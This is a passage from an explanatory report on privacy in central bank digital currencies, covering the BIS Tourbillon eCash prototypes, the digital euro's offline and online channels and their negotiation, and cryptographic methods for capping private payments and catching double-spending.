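The central bank cannot match a blinded coin to a payment. But if Alice's phone sent the plain hash of her coin along with her withdrawal, the central bank could store the hash next to the request from her bank. When the coin came back, the central bank could use the hash to find the matching withdrawal, and Alice's bank would know that the withdrawal was hers.

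eCash 2.0 therefore sends the hashes through a mix network, which Chaum also invented. A mix network is a chain of computers, called nodes, that shuffle messages so that no one can tell who sent which. Alice's phone wraps the hash in several layers of encryption, one for each node. The first node collects a batch of messages from different customers, removes the outer layer from each, and passes them on in a random order. Every later node does the same. The last one delivers the plain hashes to the central bank, which can add them to the list without knowing whose they are.

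The BIS compares this to several people who each shuffle a deck of cards out of sight of the others. They could reconstruct the original order only if all of them wrote down what they did. In eCash 2.0, each batch gets a new team of five randomly chosen nodes, and at least one has to be honest.

Who runs the nodes therefore matters a great deal. The BIS says eCash 2.0 would need the banks and the central bank to operate them. The institutions that could learn the most from breaking the shuffle would then be responsible for running it. An independent organisation could run some of the nodes, but the payment system would also depend on that organisation.

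Even an honest shuffle hides Alice only among the customers in her batch. These customers are her anonymity set, the group within which nobody can tell who is behind a record. The set is large if 1,000 people withdraw coins of 8 in the same batch, but at three in the morning it may contain only two people.

### How colluding parties could find the payer

An annex to the BIS's report contains a threat analysis, which the report calls rudimentary. The most serious threat to privacy in the analysis is cooperation between a commercial bank and the central bank. In eCash 2.0, Alice's bank knows that she withdrew coins of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and at what time of day. The central bank can see when a hash appeared on the list and when someone spent the coin. Together, the two banks may be able to link Alice to the payment.

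Suppose that 40 customers withdrew a coin of 8 around nine o'clock, and one of those coins later pays for Bob's lamp. The payer is one of those 40 people. The payment also includes a coin of 2 from the same time, which rules out anyone who didn't withdraw both. Identifying the payer would often be even easier, because a wallet holds coins from several withdrawals. If a payment combines a coin from Monday morning with one from Thursday evening, the payer must have withdrawn coins at both times, and perhaps only one customer did. The BIS warns that statistical techniques could exploit such patterns across batches. It adds that a newer mix network design could remove the weakness, but reports no test of it.

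eCash 1.0 has no mix network and leaves no record of when a particular coin was issued, so the payer of an 8 could be anyone who has ever withdrawn one. The BIS calls its privacy unconditional. That is true of the signatures, but the annex also describes an attack that needs only a supermarket and a bank. The supermarket tells the bank how much an anonymous customer spent, and the bank looks for customers who live nearby and have withdrawn at least that much.

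Many people will have withdrawn enough for a 10-unit purchase, but few will have withdrawn enough for a 40,000-unit one. People who make large payments are therefore easier to identify in practice, even though the prototypes treat payments of all sizes alike. Under the report's security requirements, nobody should be able to link payments to withdrawals, even through collusion, but according to its own analysis neither prototype fully meets these requirements.

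Quantum computers threaten the payer's anonymity in eCash 2.0 as well. The blind signatures would still protect Alice, but a quantum computer could break the mix network's encryption and reduce her anonymity set to one. An attacker could record the messages now and decrypt them years later. The prototype lacked quantum-safe encryption for the mix network, and the BIS recommends it.

The annex also describes a more ordinary problem with eCash 1.0. A dishonest merchant could take a payment and claim that it never arrived, perhaps blaming a bad connection. Alice would struggle to prove that she paid, because nothing ties her to the coins on the spent list.

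### How fast the prototypes were

The project team tested the prototypes with four fictional banks and a fictional central bank, on cloud servers and mobile phones. Anonymised data from a Swiss payment system supplied a realistic pattern of payments. At first, the system handled about 250 payments per second, and the central bank took about 40 seconds on average to respond. The team then improved the code, used more powerful machines and added copies of the central bank's servers. These changes cut the response time to about five milliseconds, and a complete payment took about a second.

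The team repeated the tests with quantum-safe blind signatures, which rely on a mathematical problem that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently.

| Maximum payments per second | eCash 1.0 | eCash 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signatures | 2,452 | 2,269 |
| Quantum-safe signatures | 11 | 20 |

The BIS describes the drop as a factor of more than 200. That is right for eCash 1.0, which became about 223 times slower, but eCash 2.0 became only about 113 times slower. The report doesn't explain why the more complicated prototype slowed down less.

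A system running constantly at 2,452 payments per second could process about 212 million payments a day. At 11 per second, it could process fewer than a million, and real payments bunch together at busy times. The RSA figures are encouraging for a small or medium-sized country, although the test involved no real customers and mainly covered payments in which nothing went wrong.

The quantum-safe figures partly reflect an unfinished implementation. Customers could withdraw or spend only one coin at a time, and rebalancing did not work. The BIS estimates that withdrawing four coins in parallel would be four times faster. But quantum-safe signatures also inherently require more computation. With RSA, Alice's phone multiplies before the signature and divides after it, while the quantum-safe scheme requires a zero-knowledge proof at both stages.

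These signatures may not be what eCash 2.0 needs most urgently. RSA blinding already protects the payer from quantum computers, and the unspent list already stops counterfeits. Only the mix network remains exposed, so making it quantum-safe might help eCash 2.0 more than making the coins quantum-safe. eCash 1.0 has no unspent list, so a forger who broke its RSA keys could make coins that nobody could tell from real ones.

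### The travel rule, and what came next

Payer anonymity may also conflict with financial regulation. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has a "travel rule" that requires institutions to pass on information about the payer when they send a payment to another institution. In Tourbillon, Bob's bank has no such information to pass on. The BIS says in a footnote that the rule may apply to CBDCs and could then be an obstacle to payer anonymity, but leaves the legal analysis to others. This is a large question to leave open, because the project's main result is that payer anonymity is feasible. If the rule did apply, lawmakers would have to make an exception, perhaps for small payments, and the design would then need the kind of limit that the prototypes lack.

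The BIS lists Tourbillon as concluded, and no central bank appears to have developed the prototypes further. Research on the techniques has continued. In 2026, Nijsse and Pinto still considered blind signatures promising for CBDCs, and *Qurrency* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposed a platform for digital assets that is meant to be private, auditable and secure against quantum computers.

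The closest thing to a practical trial is GNU Taler, whose software Chaum and colleagues based their design on. It isn't a CBDC, because a private company issues the coins. GNU Taler (2025) announced that the system was legally operating in Swiss francs, but called it a public beta because no shops accepted it yet. The German bank GLS had planned to issue the coins in euros but withdrew in January 2026, for reasons the project describes as unrelated to Taler. According to GNU Taler's *Getting ready to operate Taler in Germany* (2026), a new company will take over as issuer and apply to the German financial regulator for a licence. The application could show how a regulator treats a payment system in which only the payee is identified, though a licence for a private issuer would not settle what the law requires of a central bank.

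## The digital euro: more privacy offline than online

The planned digital euro would offer two payment channels with different degrees of privacy, whereas Project Tourbillon gives payers the same anonymity however they pay. An offline payment, made between two nearby devices, would leave no record at a bank. Banks would monitor online payments much as they monitor transfers today. In shops that have to accept both, the payer would choose which to use.

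The ECB needs an EU law before it can issue the currency. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of the digital euro* (2023) started the process in June 2023. The Council of the European Union, which represents member states' governments, set out its own version in its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2025), and the Parliament settled its position in mid-2026. The law firm Freshfields' *Europe’s digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026) compares the two positions. Both include an online version and an offline version intended to work like cash, so the two channels will probably survive the negotiations, though their details may change.

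### A payment between two phones

Suppose Alice buys another lamp from Bob, this time for €30, and they meet in person. Under the Council's text, an offline payment would work like this:

1. Alice's payment service provider, usually her bank, registers her phone as a local storage device. This means that the phone contains tamper-resistant hardware that can hold digital euros itself.
2. On Monday, Alice moves €60 from her digital euro account to the phone.
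3. On Saturday, she holds her phone close to Bob's. The phones exchange data, hers deducts €30 and his adds €30. The payment is final once both have updated their balances, and neither phone needs an internet connection.
4. Bob keeps the €30 on his phone or moves it to his own account.

Loading and unloading leave records. The bank knows who Alice is, that she loaded €60, and which device she used. The Council compares this to a cash machine, where the bank sees the withdrawal but not what the customer does with the banknotes. The bank may keep the phone's identifier only for as long as it provides the offline service, and may not process personal data about the payment to Bob. EU anti-money-laundering law normally requires banks to retain transaction records, but the Council's text exempts offline payments from this duty.

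Offline payments would leave so little data that the Council needed a separate way to pay banks for them. For an online sale, the shop's bank would pay a small fee to the customer's bank. An offline sale would leave no transaction data to show which bank should get the fee, so the shop's bank would pay into a pool managed by the ECB. The ECB would divide the money among banks according to how much loading and unloading they handle.

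Bank records of loading and unloading can still hint at an offline payment. If Alice loads €137.40 and Bob unloads the same amount an hour later, an investigator with both banks' records can guess that Alice paid Bob. Round sums several days apart would be very weak evidence. The investigator might learn more from the phones if they keep a payment history.

### A payment through the central bank's system

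Now suppose that Bob lives in another city and will post the lamp. Alice has to pay online:

1. She enters Bob's name and his phone number, which he has registered as an alias. The banks verify that the two belong together.
2. A look-up service finds Bob's digital euro access number, a pseudonym for his account.
3. The Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries, settles the payment on its own infrastructure. It deducts €30 from Alice's holding and adds €30 to Bob's.
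4. Both banks keep a record of the payment and watch for signs of money laundering.

The two channels would show different things to the people and institutions involved:

| Who | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The amount, and Bob in person | The amount, and Bob's name or alias |
| Bob | The amount, and Alice in person | The amount, and Alice's address for the delivery |
| Alice's bank | Only that she loaded €60 earlier | Who Alice is, how much she paid and to which account |
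| Bob's bank | Only that he unloaded money, if he does | Who Bob is, how much he received and from which account |
| ECB | Nothing about the payment | The payment, under pseudonyms |
| An investigator with access to the banks' records | Loading and unloading | The payment and both names |

Tourbillon left open whether a CBDC has to follow the travel rule, which requires passing on the payer's details. The Council would apply the EU's version of the rule to online digital euro payments, which would rule out Tourbillon's kind of payer anonymity for them.

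The ECB itself can see less about online payments. It generates the access numbers, but only Alice's bank can tell which number is hers. The Council would forbid the central banks to ask for the information that connects numbers to names. The central banks would also have to protect the data, for example through encryption, and keep the list of access numbers separate from the settlement system.

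But Alice would keep the same access number even if she moved her account to another bank, so in the BIS's terms her payments would be pseudonymous to the ECB, not anonymous. The ban on asking for names is also only a legal protection that a later parliament could repeal, whereas nobody can order the ECB to hand over offline payment records that never existed.

Banks would check their digital euro customers against sanctions lists at least once a day instead of screening each payment. According to the Council, banks that screen every transfer flag a large number of payments, most of them innocent, and an instant payment leaves no time to review them. In the ECB's voucher prototype, by contrast, the AML authority looked for banned users in each payment that vouchers did not cover.

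### Why only nearby payments are private

The Council treats distance as the main difference in risk. It argues that an online digital currency could be more useful to criminals than cash because it would be almost as easy to spend, without the difficulty of carrying it. Moving €1 million in €200 notes means transporting 5,000 of them and handing them over, while an online payment could move the same sum across Europe in seconds. J.P. Koning's point that collecting the ransom is the riskiest part of extortion applies here too, because an offline payment would force the extortionist to meet the victim or send someone else.

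Offline payments require people to meet, as cash does, but a phone holding €1 million is no heavier than one holding €50. The Council therefore considers it essential, for preventing money laundering, to limit how much a device can hold and how much it can pay at once. Apart from the Council's argument, the limits also reduce the damage from double-spending. Unlike a Tourbillon coin, an offline payment doesn't pass through the central bank, so the hardware in Alice's phone has to stop her from spending the same money twice. If someone broke that hardware, a low limit would at least slow them down. A comparable limit on computing hardware would also depend on chips that their owners can't alter.

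The draft law gives no figures for the offline limits. Under the Council's text, the Commission would set them in a procedure that involves the member states. A country could ask for a lower payment limit on its territory if it showed, with objective data, that the common limit was riskier than its existing rules for cash. The Commission could also temporarily raise the limits after a natural disaster or a major cyberattack. These procedures make it harder to reduce how much people can spend privately than under the voucher scheme, where the issuer could simply change the allotment, but the limits could still fall without a new law.

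A limit on the device also differs from an anonymity budget. If the limit were €300, Alice could load and spend that amount ten times in a month, making €3,000 in private payments. Vouchers would have capped that total. However, each reload leaves a record, so her bank would know roughly how much she spent offline, though not on what, and could ask questions if the sums looked odd.

The limits also restrict receivers. If Bob collects offline money from a hundred people, his phone soon reaches its limit, and he has to unload the money, spend it or find more devices. His bank sees how much he is collecting if he unloads the money, but sees nothing if he spends it offline. A group of people who only paid each other could therefore keep money hidden from their banks for a long time, as they can with banknotes.

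Legislators themselves, including the Council, worry that offline payments could be used for money laundering. The European Parliament's *Digital euro*, an account of the law's progress, describes a 2025 draft by Fernando Navarrete, the member responsible for the file. It would have let the Commission impose extra caps on offline holdings to combat laundering. Nobody can yet say how large the problem would be, because it depends on limits that haven't been set.

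Secjure's *From Cash to Code* (2025) argues that the Commission's proposal promises cash-like anonymity but fails to deliver it in practice, especially for offline payments. The criticism seems justified when it comes to getting access to the money, because a user of the offline digital euro needs an account and a registered device, while anyone can accept banknotes without dealing with a bank. Once the money is on the phone, the Council's version comes much closer to the privacy of cash, provided that the hardware and the banks do what the law requires.

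### A cap on holdings, not on payments

Apart from the offline limits, each user would have a holding limit, a cap on how many digital euros they may own in total. This limit is meant to protect banks. If people could move all their savings into central bank money, banks would lose deposits they use to fund loans, possibly very quickly in a crisis. The Council also rules out interest on digital euros, which makes them less attractive as savings.

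The holding limit doesn't restrict the size of an online payment. Suppose the limit is €3,000 and Alice holds €2,900. If she receives €500, the system sends €400 to her ordinary bank account. If she holds €100 and buys furniture for €5,000, the system transfers the other €4,900 from her bank account. The Council calls these transfers the waterfall and the reverse waterfall, and users must authorise them in advance. A large purchase goes through the online channel and gets the same AML/CFT treatment as a small one.

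Alice may open accounts with several banks, but she must divide one limit among them. Each bank therefore must check whether a new customer already has digital euros elsewhere. The voucher scheme had the same difficulty with duplicate accounts. The Council suggests that the central banks support this check with a single access point, which would list user identifiers and their limits. Only the relevant banks could link an identifier to a user.

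This would reveal far less than a register of everyone's payments, but it would still be a central index of everyone who uses the currency. Regulators who wanted to add up a customer's computing across several providers would face a similar choice.

The institutions disagree about who should set the holding limit. The Commission's proposal gave the ECB broad discretion. As Freshfields explains, the Parliament now wants the Commission to set an overall ceiling based on an ECB recommendation, which the Parliament and the Council could reject but not amend. The Council wants to set the ceiling itself, also on an ECB recommendation, and review it at least every two years. The ECB would then choose the limits below that ceiling. If the Council did not decide within six months, the ECB could follow its own recommendation, so that a political deadlock would not delay the currency.

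Businesses could hold far fewer digital euros than individuals. According to Freshfields, the Parliament would write into the law a near-total ban on holdings by companies and other legal persons. The Council would leave their limit to the ECB, while hinting that it could be zero. Shops would still have to be able to accept digital euros under either proposal, so the Council would let them exceed their limit during the day and transfer the takings to their bank accounts in the evening.

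The Council gives two main reasons for treating companies more strictly. They can move large sums at short notice, and their number is hard to predict because one person can set up several. The second reason would matter for any limit on companies. Alice cannot get a second limit by opening a second account, since the banks can recognise her, but a second company is a separate legal person. People could therefore get around a per-company limit by setting up more companies, unless someone tracked who owned them. The near-total ban avoids this problem because extra companies add nothing when each has a limit of zero. Regulators of computing could not copy the ban, since large compute customers are nearly always companies and their computer use is what the regulators want to oversee.

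### The proposed threshold for small online payments

The digital euro came closest to an amount-based privacy threshold in a proposal from the EU's data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion in October 2023, the EDPB and EDPS (2023) "strongly recommend" a privacy threshold for online payments. Nobody would trace online or offline payments below that threshold for AML/CFT purposes.

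The Board had already asked for such a threshold in October 2022. CMS Law-Now's *European data board recommends reforming legal framework for introduction of digital euro* (2022) reports that small payments would be exempt from the checks and would not appear in the records of the payer's or payee's bank. This would give more privacy than the anonymity vouchers, which spared a payment the AML authority's check but left a record with each intermediary.

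The Commission wrote its proposal eight months after this first request but left out the threshold, so the authorities asked again. Cyprus Mail's *EU data watchdog urges more privacy safeguards for digital euro* (2023) reported that concern about the anonymity of small payments was slowing the law's approval. The ECB had been more open to the idea of a threshold in 2022, but left the choice to legislators.

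In May 2024, France also raised the subject in the Council by circulating an informal discussion paper, *Non-paper on selective privacy for offline and online digital euro transactions*. But the Council's mandate of December 2025 places online payments under the ordinary AML/CFT rules, and its explanation makes no exception for small amounts. Under the mandate, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority would only define simplified customer checks for low-risk cases. These checks would save customers some paperwork but would not stop banks from recording customers' purchases.

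The Parliament's version probably has no such threshold either. Freshfields describes the remaining privacy dispute as being about technical safeguards and which personal data the banks and central banks may process, and mentions no threshold. This is weak evidence because its overview covers only selected issues, but an exemption for small online payments would differ strikingly from the Council's text, so Freshfields would probably have mentioned it.

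The proposal also has a practical weakness. The Board defined the threshold by the value of a single payment, so users could split a large payment into smaller ones that fall below it. The banks would have no record of these small payments and could not add them up. According to the crypto news site Coinlive, the joint opinion named no specific amount for the threshold. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on digital euro* reports that the authorities also wanted an obligation to reduce the risk of small online payments through technical measures at the design stage. One such measure would be to count a user's private payments without recording them.

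The threshold would also be hard to fit into the online channel as the Council describes it. Online digital euros exist as entries in the Eurosystem's settlement system, and a payment changes two of those entries. The Board's position was consistent, because it wanted a currency that people could pass directly to each other both online and offline, without accounts. The legislators kept direct payment for the offline channel and accounts for the online one. Unless the ECB redesigned online payments, a privacy threshold would depend on banks deleting or ignoring data they had received.

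The EDPB and EDPS also had doubts about a central mechanism for detecting fraud in online payments. They asked for better evidence that it was necessary or, failing that, a less intrusive measure. The Council kept the mechanism as an option for the ECB, and defends it on the grounds that a single bank often sees too little of a fraud to recognise it. The mechanism would process only online payments and would not identify individual users.

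### The negotiations and the 2027 pilot

The law took so long mainly because legislators disagreed about whether Europe needed an online digital euro. According to the European Parliament, its first lead negotiator, Stefan Berger, presented a draft in February 2024 that never came to a vote, and he stepped down that December. In November 2025 his successor, Navarrete, proposed introducing the offline version first and adding the online version only if the Commission found no suitable private payment system that covered Europe. If the Parliament and the Council had accepted this, the digital euro might have existed only in its more private offline version.

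The Council of the European Union held 39 working meetings and technical seminars before agreeing on a text in December 2025. In the Parliament, data protection and holding limits were still open at the end of April 2026, according to *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro* (Pitz, 2026). The economic affairs committee adopted its position in June, and the Parliament's final text left out Navarrete's condition for the online version. On 9 July, the full Parliament rejected objections from two right-wing groups and approved talks with the Council, due to start on 13 July, according to *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (Bonini, 2026).

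Negotiators had still not reached an agreement by early December 2026. ANSA's *Sull'euro digitale trattative Ue nella notte, ma ancora fumata nera* reports that a session of more than 14 hours on 18 and 19 November stalled over merchant fees and over people under sanctions that the EU does not recognise, such as the US sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. The second dispute arises because users must identify themselves to open an account. Anyone can use a banknote, but a bank can refuse an account to someone another government has blacklisted, and that person would then be unable to use the digital euro either online or offline. ABC Color's *El BCE comenzará la prueba piloto del euro digital* (2026) also lists the holding limit among the points under discussion. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Eurosummit* reports that the leaders of the euro countries asked on 26 November for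 the law to be finished by the end of the year.

The ECB is preparing a pilot for the second half of 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* describes a "beta digital euro" that resembles the planned currency but is not legal tender. Staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks will use it to pay merchants in shops, online and on mobile devices, with the help of 36 payment service providers. The pilot can show whether the payments work, but it will reveal little about how much the public would use the more private channel. It will also reveal little about laundering, since central bank employees are unlikely to attempt it while their employer is watching. If the law passes in time, the ECB aims to be ready to issue the digital euro in 2029.

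## Counting small payments toward a limit without recording them

The EU's data protection authorities wanted small online payments in digital euros to go unrecorded, but their threshold applied to each payment separately, so users could get around it by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

US banks have dealt with splitting for decades. When they apply the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash, they must add up all the cash they know one person has deposited that day. A customer with $27,000 can still avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Congress therefore made it a crime in 1986 to split deposits to avoid a report, which is known as structuring, even if the money was earned legally.

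Whether splitting deposits counts as structuring depends on the customer's intentions. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 in takings every evening isn't structuring, although its bank statement looks much like that of a customer who is. Prosecutors also need the bank's records of the small deposits to find a pattern in them. A private tier for small payments is designed to leave no such records, so nobody could detect the splitting afterwards.

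The limit therefore has to apply to a person over a period. The ECB's vouchers enforced such a limit, but Alice's intermediary could work out how much she had spent by counting her vouchers. Cryptographers have found ways to enforce the limit while hiding the total from everyone except Alice.

### Five ways to supervise private payments

Nardelli and colleagues, who work at the Bank of Italy, sort the methods for supervising private payments into five groups:

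- An anonymity budget caps how much a user can pay anonymously, and each anonymous payment uses up part of it.
- Operating limits cap what a user can do at all, such as the size of a payment, the balance, or the total sent in a month.
- Revocable anonymity lets an authority uncover a user's identity under certain conditions.
- Coin tracing lets an authority mark particular coins and follow the money from one owner to the next.
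- Verification without disclosure lets a user or bank prove that hidden records obey a rule without showing the records.

The groups overlap, because users often prove that they have kept to an operating limit without disclosing their payments. Revocable anonymity and coin tracing help investigators after a crime, but they require someone to hold the power to identify users. Budgets and limits can work without that power, though they give investigators little information, as Nardelli and colleagues point out.

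Alice can still pay after her anonymity budget runs out, though not privately, whereas a payment usually fails once she reaches an operating limit. An anonymity budget therefore suits a currency that people also need for large purchases.

Anonymity budgets are older than the ECB's vouchers. In 2006, Jan Camenisch and colleagues proposed a public limit on how many coins a customer could anonymously pay to a merchant. *UTT* (Tomescu, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) describes a payment system in which users can send a limited amount anonymously each month. Payments above that limit either become public or go through an audit whose rules the operator can choose. According to Nardelli and colleagues, an auditor can also renew the budget or approve an extra payment after asking for details. The budget is a special token included in every anonymous payment. It works like a single voucher for the whole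 month, except that only the user can see how much is left.

Nardelli and colleagues write in their survey that PRCash, a design from 2019, caps the anonymous money a user can receive in a period. A recipient who goes over the cap must attach their identity, encrypted so that only the regulator can read it. Brugeres, Languille and colleagues, in *Fast, private and regulated payments in asynchronous networks*, describe the cap as a limit on spending instead. The survey's account is probably right, since it explains what the recipient has to do. A cap on receipts would also close a gap in the voucher scheme, where Alice could give cash to a hundred acquaintances and have each of them privately pay Bob.

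One extension of Zerocash, a private cryptocurrency design, rejects any payment above a set size unless an authority signs it. That rule alone doesn't stop people from splitting a large payment into smaller ones. To prevent this, Jonas Gross and colleagues' CBDC design has each account keep a running total of what its owner has spent in the current period.

AQQUA, a 2024 design, keeps hidden counters of each account's balance, total sent and total received. An auditor can pick a user and ask them to reveal the counters' values on two past dates. If the total sent was 300 on the first date and 380 on the second, the user sent 80 in between. The auditor learns this sum but not how many payments it covers or who received them. Afterwards, the user scrambles the account again so that the auditor can't follow its later activity.

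*A Digital Currency Architecture for Privacy and Owner-Custodianship* (Goodell, Al-Nakib and Tasca, 2021) suggests a simpler approach, in which a regulator could cap how much money customers withdraw into private wallets and set higher or lower caps for particular individuals or businesses. This needs no hidden counter, but the bank learns roughly how much each customer spends privately. The paper also rejects adding privacy to a fully traceable system afterwards, and gives anonymity vouchers as an example.

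### Adding amounts that nobody can see

Suppose Alice may spend 100 units privately this month, and she pays 40, 35 and 20. To check that she is within the limit, the central bank has to add three numbers that it can't see. It can do this with commitments, which are numbers that hide the amounts but prevent Alice from changing them later.

The usual kind, a Pedersen commitment, is

c = gᵛ · hʳ.

Here v is the amount, r is a random number that Alice keeps secret, and g and h are public. As with the blind signatures in Project Tourbillon, all results are remainders after division by a fixed large number. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents:

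(gᵛ · hʳ) · (gʷ · hˢ) = gᵛ⁺ʷ · hʳ⁺ˢ.

The product of the commitments to v and w is therefore a commitment to v + w. The example of Alice's month below uses g = 4, h = 9 and remainders after division by 227, though these numbers are far too small to be secure.

| Payment | Random number r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 4⁴⁰ · 9³ leaves 134 |
| 35 | 8 | 4³⁵ · 9⁸ leaves 147 |
| 20 | 6 | 4²⁰ · 9⁶ leaves 108 |

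The central bank sees only 134, 147 and 108. It multiplies them, divides by 227 and gets a remainder of 167. Alice knows that the payments add up to 95 and the random numbers to 17, and 4⁹⁵ · 9¹⁷ leaves the same remainder.

None of these numbers reveals an amount. For example, 134 fits a payment of 36 with r = 8 just as well as a payment of 40 with r = 3. If Alice could find this alternative, she could claim to have paid 36. She can find it by trial and error with numbers this small, but not with full-sized ones, provided that nobody knows which power of g gives h.

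A large enough quantum computer could work out that exponent. Its owner could then get around the limit but still couldn't read the amounts in old commitments, because each commitment is consistent with every possible amount. With RSA blinding, too, such a computer would make cheating possible but wouldn't reveal what had been hidden.

### Proving that the total is below the limit

The central bank now holds a commitment to 95 but doesn't know the number. Alice has to show that the number is at most 100, so she uses a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two bounds.

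In one way to build the proof, the central bank divides g¹⁰⁰ by the commitment to Alice's total, which gives a commitment to what is left of her allowance, 100 minus her total. Alice then proves that this hidden remainder can be written with seven binary digits, which means it is between 0 and 127. Her remainder is 5, or 0000101, so she can give the proof.

The next day Alice tries to pay another 10, which would bring her total to 105 and her remainder to −5. The arithmetic in the exponents wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so in a real system −5 is the same as a positive number with more than 70 digits. That number doesn't fit in seven binary digits, so Alice can't produce the proof, and the payment either fails or goes through the identified route.

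Each payment also needs its own range proof. Otherwise Alice could "pay" someone −20 units and lower her total from 95 to 75.

This hides the amounts, but the central bank still has to know which commitments to multiply. If it kept a file of Alice's commitments, it would know when and how often she paid. In several designs, Alice's phone therefore keeps the total, and the central bank only signs it. In outline, her third payment works like this:

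1. Her phone holds a record of her total so far, 75, with the central bank's signature on a commitment to it.
2. The phone makes a new commitment, to 95. It also reveals a serial number that belongs to the old record and that nobody has seen before.
3. It sends a zero-knowledge proof that the central bank signed the old record, that the new total is the old one plus this payment, and that the new total is at most 100. The proof doesn't show which signed record Alice used.
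4. The central bank checks the proof and the serial number, and signs the new record.

The serial number stops Alice from reusing an older record with a lower total, because she would have to reveal the same number again. Since each number appears only once, the central bank can't use the numbers to link her payments.

### Who keeps the running total

*Platypus* (Wüst, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for a CBDC with a single central bank. *PayOff* (Beer, Zingg and colleagues, 2024) is a design for offline payments based on the European Commission's proposal for the digital euro. Each user's record contains their balance, their holding limit and the number of payments they have sent. To accept money, the recipient's phone must prove that the new balance stays within the holding limit. If the limit is 300 and the current balance is 280, the phone can't produce a proof for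 a payment of 30.

Bob might try to get around the limit by asking three people for 100 each and leaving their payments outside his wallet until he needs them. PayOff prevents this by tying each payment request to Bob's current record. Once he accepts one payment, his record changes, and the other two payments no longer match it.

PayOff limits how much people hold but not how much they spend. It proves the entire change to Bob's record in zero knowledge, so a designer could probably add a monthly total to the record and prove updates to it the same way. Because the proof also covers the addition, there is no need to multiply Pedersen commitments.

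Brugeres and colleagues' Paxpay system keeps the total in a "compliance coin". Whenever Alice pays, her phone must spend this coin along with her money and create a new one with the updated total. The limit covers everything she has spent since she joined, so the total never resets. A regulator could raise the limit by 100 every month, but then unused allowance would accumulate, which the expiry of the ECB's vouchers was meant to prevent.

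PEReDi spreads the central bank's role across a group of validators. The payer and the recipient update their accounts together, and enough validators must sign the results. If enough of them cooperate, they can also decrypt a payment and see who made it. Users must therefore trust the validators not to do this without good reason.

| Design | Who keeps the count | At the limit | What the authority sees | Reported speed |
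|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTT | The user, in a budget token | The payment becomes public or goes to an auditor | Neither names nor amounts within the budget | Almost 1,000 payments per second, or over 10,000 with the work divided among 60 groups of servers |
| PEReDi | The user, in a hidden account that the validators sign | The payment fails | Nothing, unless enough validators agree to decrypt | About 3 seconds to create a proof and half a second to check it |
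| Paxpay | The user, in a compliance coin | The payment fails | No names or amounts | 925 payments per second, but up to 7 seconds to create one |
| PayOff | The user's device | The recipient can't accept the payment | No names or amounts, unless someone spends money twice | 143 payments per second without parallel processing |

The speeds come from different tests on different machines, so comparing them doesn't show which design is fastest. Brugeres and colleagues write that Paxpay outperforms all existing protocols, but their comparison table leaves out UTT, for which Tomescu and colleagues report about the same speed. Beer and colleagues estimate that the central bank would need 35 processor cores to handle 5,000 PayOff payments per second, about the average rate of credit card payments in the United States in 2021. The central bank therefore seems able to count payments privately with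 modest hardware. Speed on users' devices is the bigger problem, since a seven-second wait at a till would annoy most shoppers.

How a system handles payments over the limit also affects privacy. In UTT, a payment that goes to the auditor suggests that the sender has used up their budget. In Paxpay, Alice's phone can't create a valid payment that would exceed her limit, so it sends nothing and the validators never learn that she reached it.

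Paxpay and PayOff also depend on the setup of their proof system, Groth16. The setup uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could prove false claims, such as that they were still within the limit. According to Nardelli and colleagues, operators usually have many people run the setup together in public. The setup is then safe if at least one of them destroys their share of the secret.

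### When someone breaks the secure chip

For offline payments, the planned digital euro relies on tamper-resistant hardware to prevent double-spending. Beer and colleagues call it naive to assume that nobody will break this hardware. Without other protections, a single compromised device could create unlimited counterfeit money. An attacker might not even need to read the chip's secrets, since resetting a wallet to an earlier balance is enough. Beer and colleagues also doubt that restricting payments to nearby devices would limit fraud much, because accomplices could relay the signal over long distances.

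PayOff uses the chip as a first barrier and adds a way to identify anyone who gets past it. Each offline payment carries a serial number and a tag, which is a number of the form

t = i + s · k.

Here i identifies the payer, s is the commitment to the payer's new record, and k is a secret number that changes with each payment. The central bank sees t and s. One payment gives it one equation with two unknowns, i and k, so it learns nothing about i.

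Suppose Alice has broken her chip and uses the same money to pay both Carol and Bob. The two payments have the same serial number and the same k, but different values of s. The central bank gets two equations and can solve them. If i = 7 and k = 3, and the two values of s are 5 and 9, the tags are

7 + 5 · 3 = 22 and 7 + 9 · 3 = 34.

The tags differ by 12 and the values of s by 4, so k is 3. Then i = 22 − 15 = 7, which is Alice's number in the register. She can't protect herself by sending a false tag, because each payment includes a zero-knowledge proof that the tag is correct, and the recipient's phone checks the proof. Breaking the chip doesn't help her forge proofs.

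Identifying Alice doesn't recover the money. Offline payments in digital euros are meant to be final, and Beer and colleagues take this to mean that recipients keep what they accepted and the central bank bears the loss. In their example, Alice has 1,200 units and pays 1,000 to Carol, then the same 1,000 to Bob. If Bob goes online first, the central bank accepts his money as real and treats Carol's as counterfeit, even though Alice paid her first. Carol can keep the money, but to go on using her wallet she has to identify herself, say how much she received and show the chain of payments behind it.

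This is hard on Carol if she is innocent, but if recipients could keep counterfeit money anonymously, Alice could send it to accomplices. Carol can't put off identifying herself forever, because wallets expire unless their owners regularly synchronise them with the central bank. But Alice can keep copying the same money until two of its recipients have gone online. Her balance limits the size of each copy but not the number of copies, so the synchronisation period may matter as much to the central bank's losses as the holding limit.

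The central bank could also abuse the scheme by falsely claiming that Carol's money was counterfeit, which would force her to reveal who she is. Beer and colleagues suggest requiring the central bank to prove that someone spent the money twice, but they didn't build this into their prototype. The central bank might also link payments by their timing, when a phone goes online and uploads several at once. Random delays between the uploads would make this harder.

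PayOff payments become slower the longer people stay offline, because each payment must carry data about earlier ones that the central bank hasn't signed yet. For someone who has received money every day during a week offline, a payment by short-range radio would take about 1.3 seconds. After six months offline, it would take almost five seconds. A message lost at the wrong moment can also destroy money, unless the designers add a refund procedure.

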